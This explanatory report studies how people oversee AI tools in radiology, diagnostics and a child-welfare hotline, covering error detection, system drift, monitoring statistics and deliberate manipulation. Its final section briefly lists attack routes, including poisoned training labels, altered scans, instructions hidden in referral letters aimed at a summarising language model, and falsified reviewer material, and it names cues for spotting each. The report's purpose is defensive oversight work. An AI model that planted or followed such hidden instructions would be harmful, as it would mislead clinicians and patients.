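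Costs are easy to add to the formula. At an impression of strength $x$, measured from the midpoint between the curves, the odds that the output is wrong are $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{d'x}$. The radiologist should object when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Solving for $x$ gives

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

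With the same radiologist and the same 1,000 scans, the best threshold then moves a long way:

| A miss costs as much as | Best $c$ | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct answers objected to, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 1.79 | about 5 | about 2 |
| 10 false alarms | 0.73 | about 13 | about 34 |
| 49 false alarms | 0 | about 17 | about 136 |
| 100 false alarms | −0.33 | about 18 | about 220 |

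Her actual threshold of 0.56 would be best if a miss were about 14.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Her objections do more good than harm if a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad, because the 14 errors she catches then outweigh the 49 correct answers she overturns. The hospital therefore has to decide how bad a missed bleed is compared with a needless objection before anyone can tell her whether she objects too much.

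The hospital can also reduce the harm from false alarms. Instead of reversing the tool's answer on all 63 disputed scans, it could send them to a second radiologist and reverse only the answers she also objects to. If she catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates as the first reader, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 13 answers end up wrong instead of 55. However, the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated often fails.

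### Rare errors

People tend to change their threshold for reporting a target when the base rate of targets changes. They miss more targets when targets are rare and raise more false alarms when targets are common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied bias in labeling rare events using pictures of white blood cells, which people had to sort into cancerous "blast" cells and others. They first reanalysed two experiments with students who knew in advance what share of the cells were blasts. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

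For each image, the researchers drew seven judgments at random and took the majority answer. This reduced errors in most conditions, but when only 10% of the images showed blasts, it increased misses, and larger groups missed more than smaller ones. If each person is more likely than not to miss a blast, most of the group will usually miss it too. A second and third reader therefore offer less protection against rare errors than suggested by the calculation that assumes mistakes are unrelated.

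The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical images in contests for small prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The platform mixed these with feedback images, which had known answers and made up about a third of the total, and told users after each feedback image whether they had been right. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for some users and 50% for others.

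When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, users missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Both groups saw the same unlabelled images, so the feedback had changed how readily people reported a blast.

Planted faults could therefore help keep overseers ready to object, if the feedback contains far more faults than real work does, but they would also lead to more false alarms. Epping and colleagues' participants labelled cells from scratch, so the size of the effect may differ when people check AI output.

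These users missed many blasts because a 20% base rate and moderate skill make misses likely for anyone who aims at accuracy. At the middle of each range, their $d'$ was about 1.5 and their $c$ about 0.4. The threshold that gives the most correct answers at that base rate would have been about 0.9, which is stricter than theirs, so the misses don't show that the users were too reluctant to report blasts.

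Another part of the experiment supports this reading. Half the users gave a probability for each image instead of a yes or no. The researchers corrected each person's probabilities with the formula

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

where $p$ is now the stated probability, $f(p)$ is the corrected one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to that person's answers on the feedback images. With 20% blasts in the feedback, the corrected probabilities led to misses on about 60% of the blasts and false alarms on only about 3% of the other cells. A well-calibrated judge who reports only what is more likely than not will let many rare cases through.

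The researchers got much better results by averaging nine people's probabilities and then correcting the average. Misses fell to around 9%, with false alarms still at around 3%. With nine yes-or-no votes on each image, the miss rate was 28%. Averaging cancels much of the random noise in individual judgments, and the correction then improves the group's threshold. Yes-or-no votes discard information about how sure each person was.

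### Too much trust and too little

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a radiologist misses a bleed on an unflagged scan. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist mistakes calcium for blood because the tool highlighted it. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that complex tasks and time pressure can make automation bias worse, and that holding people accountable can reduce it.

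In signal detection terms, automation bias could be either too strict a threshold for objecting or a loss of sensitivity. A radiologist using an AI tool may see something odd on the scan but accept the tool's output anyway, which is the threshold problem. Or she may hardly look at the scan, which lowers her sensitivity because she has little evidence to judge by. Telling her to be more sceptical could help with the first problem, but with the second it would mostly make her object at random.

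*Check the box!* measured how much checking people did when an AI system helped them select personnel. One group was told that the system could make errors, another that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group was told neither. In the first task, people warned about errors spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detail pages, compared with 48 in the control group. On the pages one level above, they spent only 121 seconds, compared with 234 in the control group. They seem to have checked less material in more detail. The responsibility group's times were closer to the control group's. The evidence for these differences is tentative because each group had only about 30 people and individuals varied enormously. Time spent on a page also doesn't show whether anyone found an error there.

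People also make the opposite mistake of disregarding a system's advice after seeing it err, which researchers call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the truth, while studies of aversion mostly concern predictions about people's future behaviour. But recent work has found people rejecting good advice in medical diagnosis too.

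### Advice or independent judgment

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of combining people with AI. In the usual method, the AI gives advice and a person decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers used ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They built the three-way decisions afterwards by combining answers people had given without AI advice. Independent judgment did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

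The cases where the person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total, explain this result. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. The AI was right more often than not, but people were stubborn in both situations, so the 80% figure alone isn't evidence of good oversight.

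In terms of error detection, these people objected to 80% of the wrong advice and 66% of the correct advice. Their $d'$ was only about 0.43, far below the imaginary radiologist's 2.17, so they were poor at telling wrong advice from correct advice. Their $c$ was about −0.63, which means they were very ready to object. The figures cover only cases where people disagreed with the AI, so they leave out errors that a person and the AI shared, which nobody could notice.

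The tiebreakers agreed with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, and went against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The same calculation gives them a $d'$ of about 0.48, barely higher than that of the people with advice, so the gain seems to come mainly from siding with the AI more often. Berger and colleagues blame both poor discrimination and too little reliance on the AI, and these averages suggest that too little reliance matters more.

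The alternative needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and it lets through more of the AI's errors when the AI and the first person disagree. It also depends on people being good at the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in 3 of 16 comparisons, all three on fake hotel reviews, which people could identify only 51% of the time. An overseer working alone may not benefit from judging before seeing the AI's answer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* found in an experiment that requiring physicians to do this didn't improve oversight.

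### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

Higher sensitivity would help an overseer more than a better threshold would. If the radiologist's $d'$ rose from 2.17 to 3, the best threshold for equal costs would catch about 58% of the errors instead of 24% and leave about 11 answers wrong instead of 17. The evidence so far is discouraging on whether explanations raise sensitivity, as designers often hope they will.

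Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. One group got no help. Three groups received recommendations from GPT-4, which were right 70% of the time. One of these groups got the recommendation alone, one got it with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one got it with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

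Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. A recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with tools for exploration lowered it by 0.21. It fell most, by 0.34, with the explanation and signs of uncertainty. People in these groups needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present. In the group without a recommendation, the criterion was close to that of people with no help. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

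A hit in this experiment meant recognising a theme, not catching an AI error, so the results show how advice affects a judgment about the task and only indirectly how well people check the AI. With 20 trials per person, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in sensitivity. But Berger and colleagues found a similar result in a much larger collection, with no clear overall pattern in sensitivity or criterion across 16 kinds of explained advice and another 50,390 decisions. Dermatologists who received explanations did no better than those who received plain advice.

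A likely reason is that an explanation gives the system's reasons for its answer, and a system can produce plausible reasons for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. By contrast, accurate confidence scores in principle provide new evidence about which outputs are more likely to be wrong, and an overseer who used that evidence well would be more sensitive.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested how people use such scores when they check facts. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants were right 68.9% of the time without the scores and 72.3% with them.

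Although the scores helped, people with scores did slightly worse than the AI alone, which would have been right 73.3% of the time. In the first stage of the experiment, with 1,501 participants, people did well when the AI was undecided, and were right on 62% of the statements to which it gave even odds. But they would have done better to follow the AI when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

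Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's score indicated certainty than when it indicated even odds. Spending less time is sensible if the scores are accurate, but it leaves little chance of catching the AI's confident errors. In this experiment, the reduced effort lowered accuracy only modestly.

The best arrangement, which used the AI's answer where it was confident and gave people the rest, was 74.9% accurate. Showing people the scores for those remaining cases made almost no difference, since accuracy without them was 74.7%. So the scores were most useful for deciding which outputs needed a person. The advantage of combining people and AI may also be shrinking, since the researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, the best mix would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone on this task.

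These results don't show that confidence scores make people better at recognising AI errors. Accuracy can rise because people follow an accurate AI more often, even if they get no better at telling its mistakes from its correct answers. To separate these effects, researchers would have to report how often people reject wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones, with and without the scores.

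General information about a system's weaknesses seems mostly to affect people's response threshold. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on automated target recognition, some participants learned whether the system tended towards false alarms or misses. This changed their response bias but had no significant effect on their sensitivity. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. It made no difference whether the AI's errors were false positives or false negatives, perhaps because the participants, unlike doctors, had no reason to think one worse than the other.

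Pointing readers to likely errors looks more promising. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which some participants read AI-written text with likely errors and omissions highlighted, while others read it without highlights. The highlights helped people catch both errors and omissions. They may have improved readers' sensitivity by showing them where to look, but they may also have made readers more willing to object to anything. Distinguishing these effects requires counting the correct passages that readers challenged as well as the errors they caught.

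### Workers who overrode wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that estimated a family's risk from administrative records and showed it as a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

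The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the correct values, so workers had sometimes seen wrong scores, though most were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the tool should have shown and compared it with what workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, excluding cases in which the law or an open investigation left workers no choice.

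Workers used the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have rated as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked only because of the fault.

Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Treating an investigation as an objection to a middling score, which is a stretch, gives a $d'$ of about 0.8. Workers were far from perfect but clearly had some ability to tell the cases apart. Later findings support their choices, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited with underestimated scores and for 15% of the others they visited in that range.

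A "wrong" score here is one that differed from the score the model should have produced, which is the kind of error De-Arteaga and colleagues could show. Even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a family. The workers may also never have suspected a fault, since someone who hears a worrying call and finds a troubling history will want an investigation whatever score is displayed. Whether the worker noticed the error makes no difference to the child, but the county learned nothing about the broken queries from decisions made without noticing it.

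The study examined past decisions, so it can't establish why these workers did so well. De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job probably helped. Workers heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the information the tool had lost. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also saw only a score, without the values behind it. Showing those values might have exposed the fault or persuaded workers that they needn't open the records. It is unclear whether people who join the hotline now, and have never done the job without a score, would catch as many errors.

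## Recognising that the system is failing

Workers on the Allegheny County hotline often overrode wrong scores, but the faulty database queries kept returning zeros because each worker was judging a family, not the tool. Recognising a failure means checking whether the system as a whole still works as it should.

An error is a single wrong output, whereas a failure is a fault in the system, or a mismatch between the system and the cases it receives, that makes its outputs worse than they should be. Either can occur without the other. If the head CT tool has a normal error rate of 2%, it misreads two scans in every hundred while working as designed. A tool that has stopped working and calls every scan clear will still be right about most patients, because most have no bleed.

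### Kinds of failure

Gaube and colleagues mention drift, technical problems in unexpected situations, and complete breakdown. It helps to separate the technical problems further, because a damaged input and an unsuitable patient call for different checks:

| Kind of failure | Example with the head CT tool | What the overseer may see | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | The server crashes, or the tool gives every scan the same score | No outputs, or outputs that never vary | Send the tool a scan whose answer is known |
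| Bad input or sensor data | A transfer fault drops some of the image slices | Outputs that look normal one at a time | Compare what the tool received with the archived scan |
| Use outside the intended conditions | Staff start using a tool built for adults on children | More errors in one kind of case | Compare current patients and scanners with those in the test data |
| Drift | Over two years, the hospital changes its scanners and its patients get older | A slow change in scores or errors | Compare this quarter with the first quarter of use |

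A breakdown that stops the outputs is the easiest failure to notice. Other failures are harder to notice because the system keeps producing answers in the usual format. The hotline tool, for example, failed because of bad input. It calculated correctly, but from false zeros.

A system can also end up outside its intended conditions without anyone deciding that it should. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments in New York's Mount Sinai Health System. For evening appointments, the model predicted an average risk of 31.7%, but patients missed 58.5% of these appointments. Women's health made up 42.2% of evening appointments and only 5.9% of the rest, so a model calibrated mostly on daytime patients was being applied to a rather different group. Conditions can also change for a single day. During heat waves, storms and floods,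 the share of missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points, and the model became worse at identifying who would miss one.

Error rates can also vary with equipment. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* examined a commercial tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high with Philips scanners. A radiologist whose department has only one make of scanner could not discover this from her own cases.

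Drift can come from changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, diseases and the way staff collect data, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Engineers distinguish covariate drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. If a hospital's patients get older, that is covariate drift. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients with a certain test result, that is concept drift, and a model that learned the old rate will be wrong about those patients even though its inputs look the same.

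Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. It cautions that the figure doesn't show how likely a pathology department's own tool is to degrade.

### When a run of errors means something

Suppose the clinical safety officer reviews 100 of the head CT tool's outputs each week and learns the truth about every one. At the normal error rate of 2%, she expects two errors, but the number will vary by chance. If errors are independent of one another, the probability of $k$ or more is

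$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{100} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.02^{\,i}\; 0.98^{\,100-i}$$

This gives a probability of about 32% for three or more errors in a week, 5% for five or more and 0.4% for seven or more. A healthy tool will therefore make at least three errors in about 17 weeks a year, and investigating each of those weeks would waste a lot of the officer's time. It will make at least seven errors in a week only about once in five years.

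It's tempting to conclude from seven errors that the tool has only a 0.4% chance of being healthy, but that doesn't follow. The officer also needs to know how often tools fail and how they behave when they do. Suppose a failing tool gets 6% of scans wrong. Exactly seven errors in 100 are then about 45 times as likely from a failing tool as from a healthy one:

$$\left(\frac{0.06}{0.02}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{0.94}{0.98}\right)^{93} \approx 45$$

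If she had put the chance of a failure at 1% beforehand, the seven errors raise the odds from 1:99 to about 45:99, a probability of 31%. But if the hospital updated its scanner software last week and she had put the chance at 10%, the same errors raise it to 83%. Knowing about the update raises the odds about as much as two more errors would. By the same calculation, three errors in a week are about half as likely from a failing tool as from a healthy one, so they should slightly reassure her, even though three is more than average.

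Waiting for seven errors in a week would make her slow to act, because a tool with a 6% error rate makes that many in only 39% of weeks. She could do better by carrying evidence over from one week to the next, as CUSUM (cumulative sum) control charts do. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions their use to track the performance of medical AI over time. In one version, designed to tell a 6% error rate from a 2% one, each error adds 1.10 to a running total and each correct output subtracts 0.04, but the total never goes below zero. It therefore takes about 26 correct outputs to cancel one error. A healthy tool has 49 correct outputs for every error, so its total keeps returning to zero. The failing tool has only about 16, so its total climbs until it crosses a limit that triggers an alarm. A lower limit catches failures sooner but causes more false alarms.

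The way errors are distributed is evidence too, as well as their number. If four scanners share the work equally and make no difference to accuracy, the chance that all seven errors come from the same scanner is 1 in 4,096, so that pattern would justify an investigation even if seven errors were a normal number. But seven errors on repeated scans of one unusual patient may be little more evidence of a failing system than one error, because they are not independent.

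### What one overseer cannot see

Few radiologists check 100 outputs a week and learn the truth about all of them. The next table shows what happens if the tool's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, for different numbers of outputs:

| Outputs checked | Errors that trigger an inquiry | Chance of a needless inquiry at 2% | Chance of an inquiry at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 or more | 1.8% | 14% |
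| 500 | 18 or more | 1.3% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 60 or more | 0.2% | 99% |

A radiologist who checks 50 outputs will probably miss the change, however carefully she reads each scan. Forty radiologists who pool their results will almost certainly find it, with fewer needless inquiries.

They have to pool confirmed errors, though, and hospitals often have only a record of how often radiologists disagreed with the tool. The imaginary radiologist who objects to 70% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones raises 63 objections per 1,000 scans when the tool is wrong on 2% of them, and 76 when it is wrong on 4%. The objection rate on the safety officer's dashboard rises by only a fifth when the errors double, because most of the original 63 objections were false alarms. The lower the radiologists' sensitivity (d′), the less the objection rate rises.

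Pooling can also hide a failure in an average. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the New York model's 2.9 million predictions, so they had almost no effect on its overall accuracy. The problem appeared when the researchers split the pooled records by time of day. An overseer therefore needs many cases and enough detail about each one to group them in useful ways.

### Feedback that arrives late or never

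All of these calculations require knowing which outputs were wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out that drift detection based on error rates needs cases with known outcomes, which makes it better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring.

It can take weeks to learn whether an AI system's prediction was right. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes took one to three days to arrive for a system that predicted transfers to intensive care, three to 14 days for one that predicted sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics. The outpatient system made 96,000 predictions during the study. At that pace, it could make another 7,000 to 10,000 predictions while waiting eight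 weeks for the outcome of one.

Overseers never find out whether some outputs were correct. If neither the head CT tool nor the radiologist finds a problem on a scan, usually nobody looks at it again unless the patient gets worse. Feedback can also mislead when people act on the output. If a model flags a patient as likely to need hospital care and a nurse's visit then keeps him at home, the warning will be recorded as a false alarm even though it was useful.

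Kopanitsa found earlier signs of trouble. Two of them, the share of missing inputs and the delay before data reached the system, can be measured as soon as the system makes a prediction. Both tended to worsen before or alongside the system's performance, and they were more closely linked to its decline than changes in patients' age or sex were. This correlation doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline, but a hospital can check for missing data every day without waiting for outcomes.

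The choice of performance measure also affected how soon the failure could be noticed. An overseer who looked only at AUROC, a common measure, would have noticed months later than one who also checked calibration. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. For the intensive care system, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months. The calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the same period, and later to 0.71. A slope below 1 usually means that high risks are overstated and low risks understated. The system still ranked patients almost as well as before, but a ward that responded to every risk above a fixed threshold would have responded to the wrong number of patients.

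Monitoring inputs has a weakness too, because a change in an input may hardly affect the model's predictions. *A global log for medical AI* gives an example from Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation that uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital care. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. Software that monitored the model's inputs detected the change in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit. In a simulation of the following 18 months, the new values moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for only about 1%. The monitoring worked, but the failure it caught was mild. An alert for every such change could soon cause the same alarm fatigue that bedside monitors cause in hospitals.

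### Finding the cause

McBride and colleagues place understanding an error between detecting it and correcting it. An overseer who skips that step may choose the wrong remedy. For example, if a transfer fault is dropping image slices and the hospital responds by retraining the tool on recent scans, the tool will learn from damaged images and may do worse once someone repairs the fault. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining only after investigating the root cause, rather than automatically after every shift.

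For the head CT tool, the safety officer could first rerun a stored set of old scans. If the answers differ from the original ones, something in the tool has changed, perhaps through an update she wasn't told about. If they are the same, the cause is more likely to be the new scans, the patients or how staff use the tool. She could then check whether the errors began around the time of an equipment change, or compare results from different scanners. A sudden start suggests a technical change and a gradual one suggests drift, although the Clalit case shows that the effects of a single equipment change can take months to appear fully in the data.

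Sometimes the cause is hard to find even with excellent data. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The researchers applied it to the records of 7.2 million veterans. Of the patients it placed in the top tenth for risk in 2016, 18.3% were admitted or died within 90 days. By 2020 the figure had fallen to 14.3%, with an estimated 18,288 more false positives. A doctor with 50 flagged patients would have seen about nine admitted or die in 2016 and seven in 2020, a difference too small to suggest that the algorithm was failing.

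Kolla and colleagues found that 19 of the algorithm's inputs had shifted, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic. These included office visits, telehealth use and several laboratory measurements. The researchers retrained the algorithm without these inputs to test whether they were causing the drift, but the drift was just as large.

Their figures suggest that much of the change has a simpler explanation, which is that hospital stays and deaths became rarer. These fell from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, while the algorithm went on flagging a tenth of all patients. If it had continued to catch the same share of true cases and wrongly flag the same share of other patients as in 2016, the rarer outcome alone would have reduced the 18.3% to about 14.9%. So most of the fall doesn't reflect a worse ability to tell patients apart. The flags had still become less useful, but a search for a broken input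 would have missed the main cause.

### Whether people notice

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, Nadine Schlicker and colleagues tested whether physicians notice a failing system while they use it. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign of a serious malfunction.

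The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.5% on the first ten sounds to 58.3% on the last ten. Since all the AI's advice on the last ten was wrong, they must have rejected it nearly six times in ten. Yet afterwards only 12.5% of them mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% did. They caught many individual errors, but most physicians didn't conclude that the system was failing.

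The physicians had enough evidence to suspect that the AI was failing. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of heart sounds without help. If the AI were 96% accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, the two would disagree on about 22% of sounds, and the chance of six or more disagreements in ten sounds would be only about 1%. But a disagreement could mean that either the physician or the AI was wrong, and the physicians seem to have doubted themselves first. Among the half who judged each sound before seeing the AI's advice, unaided accuracy held steady, but confidence in those judgments fell, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% may have encouraged this self-doubt.

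The researchers had expected that judging first would help physicians resist bad advice. In the last block, those who judged first were right on 52.1% of sounds after seeing the advice, compared with 64.6% of those who saw the advice before judging. With 24 people in each group and only ten sounds in the block, this isn't strong evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support judging first as a safeguard either. The mismatched pictures also make it hard to say what caused the results in the last block. The AI failed much faster than most real systems do, and always in the same order. A slower or more uneven decline would probably be harder to notice, especially on a busy ward.

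*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested one possible remedy, a warning in advance, in four experiments with 131 people at Paderborn University. Participants sorted either geometric shapes by hidden rules or images into real and fake, first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks before returning to 90%. Some participants were told beforehand that the AI was very good but could make mistakes. Others were also advised to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

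The fall to 75% did not clearly change how much participants said they trusted the AI. Their stated trust dropped only after the later falls, and it didn't recover when the advice did. In their behaviour, however, sensitivity fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was bad, then returned to 2.0 once the advice improved. So people seem to have noticed the decline, but experiencing it didn't make them any better at using the advice afterwards. Over the whole session, they accepted 45% of the wrong advice and 86% of the correct advice.

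The warning didn't help. Compared with working alone, warned participants gained 0.85 in sensitivity from the advice, and the others gained 0.89. Peters and Scharlau call this a worsening in their abstract, but in their discussion they call it no change with a small tendency to worsen, which fits the numbers better. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit from the warning. Warned participants used correct advice slightly less, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to be sure of. A general warning contains no information about when the system has started to fail. Its timing may also matter. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout the task reduced over-reliance.

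## Spotting malicious manipulation

When a transfer fault drops slices from a head CT scan, it does so more or less at random. An intruder who wants to hide a bleed will alter only the slices that show it. In both cases, the AI tool reading the scan receives a damaged scan and may report that the patient is fine. But because the intruder wants the scan to look normal, the signs that help an overseer recognise ordinary errors and failures become less useful, and some become misleading.

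### When someone chooses the fault

The clinical safety officer can use the tool's past error rate to estimate how many ordinary errors to expect next week. She can't use it to estimate whether somebody will tamper with a scan, because that depends on the person's motives and access. Even if the record shows no tampering, some may have gone unnoticed.

Random sampling also works badly. A sample of 598 outputs is usually enough to catch a fault that affects one output in 200. But if a hospital takes 20,000 head scans a year and an intruder alters one, a sample of that size has only a 3% chance of including it. A CUSUM chart won't catch it either, because the correct outputs that follow soon cancel out a single error.

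Even an overseer who looks at the right scan is less likely to catch a deliberately disguised error than an ordinary one. If an intruder has made a wrong output look exactly as convincing as a correct one, the imaginary radiologist's sensitivity (d′) to that kind of error is zero, and she will object to it only 5% of the time, the same rate at which she objects to correct outputs. Her employer wouldn't learn this from testing her on ordinary planted faults.

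An intruder can make one item look normal much more easily than they can make everything connected with it agree. If they alter a scan to hide a bleed, the patient still has a headache and a weak left arm, the scanner may still hold the original images, and a new scan tomorrow will show the bleed. A conflict with an outside benchmark is therefore probably the most useful of the cues that Gaube and colleagues list for spotting manipulation, as long as the intruder couldn't access the benchmark as well.

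### What someone may manipulate

Tampering can happen at several points between the making of an AI system and the overseer's screen:

| What someone changes | Example in a hospital | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the scans used to train the tool carry false labels | Errors cluster in one narrow kind of case while overall accuracy looks normal, or the data no longer match the approved copy |
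| Inputs | A scan has lost a visible bleed by the time the tool receives it | The image differs from the scanner's own copy, or doesn't fit the patient's symptoms |
| Instructions hidden in documents | A referral letter contains text aimed at the language model that summarises it | The summary contains a claim with no basis in the letter, or the model takes a step that nobody requested |
| Material shown to a reviewer | Someone edits a log or supplies a false second opinion | The log disagrees with the original records, or nobody can trace the second reviewer |

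Almost all of these cues can have innocent causes. An image may differ from the scanner's copy because of an ordinary transfer fault, and language models add baseless claims to summaries even when no one is attacking them. An overseer who finds such a discrepancy can't conclude that someone is attacking the system, but she has reason to tell the security staff before anyone repairs the file, because the repair could destroy evidence of how the change happened.

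The last row of the table differs from the others because the target is the overseer. The AI system may be working perfectly while someone feeds its overseer false information. Extra evidence normally helps an overseer, but if an attacker supplies it, each additional piece can make her more confident in the wrong answer.

### Radiologists and fake X-rays

Some of the clearest recent figures on whether professionals notice false material come from a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026 and led by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, announced the study in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). In the study, 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries looked at 264 X-ray images, half of which were synthetic (Iversen, *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection,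 study finds*, 2026). Some of the fakes came from ChatGPT and others from RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays.

ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that only seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) recognised that synthetic images were present before they were told. Once they knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly in the ChatGPT set and 70% in the RoentGen set. Guessing would have given about 50%.

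The 41% is a share of radiologists and the 75% is a share of images, so some reports are wrong to treat them as a rise in accuracy. A radiologist who became suspicious of a single fake would presumably have counted towards the 41%, even if she accepted all the others. The figures therefore don't show how much the warning helped. The 41% is also uncertain because there were so few participants, and the true share among similar radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 67%. Still, most of the participants saw many fakes without realising it, and fakes would presumably be far rarer in a real hospital.

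Warning radiologists to look out for fakes can't be the main defence, because even with the accuracy they reached after the warning, they would suspect too many genuine images for a department to function. If they were equally good at recognising real and fake images, 75% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35, and 70% to about 1.05. At 75%, a radiologist would have a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%. If one image in 1,000 were fake, she would have a three-in-four chance of catching it, but she would also suspect about 250 genuine images. Any one image she suspected would have only a 0.3% chance of being fake.

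Individual accuracy varied widely, from 58% to 92% after the warning (RT Medical) and from 62% to 78% for the RoentGen images (Healthcare in Europe). RSNA reports that years of experience made no difference, but that specialists in bones and joints were significantly more accurate than other radiologists. The study had only 17 participants, so there can't have been many such specialists. If the result holds up, it suggests that detailed knowledge of what a bone should look like helps more than years of experience.

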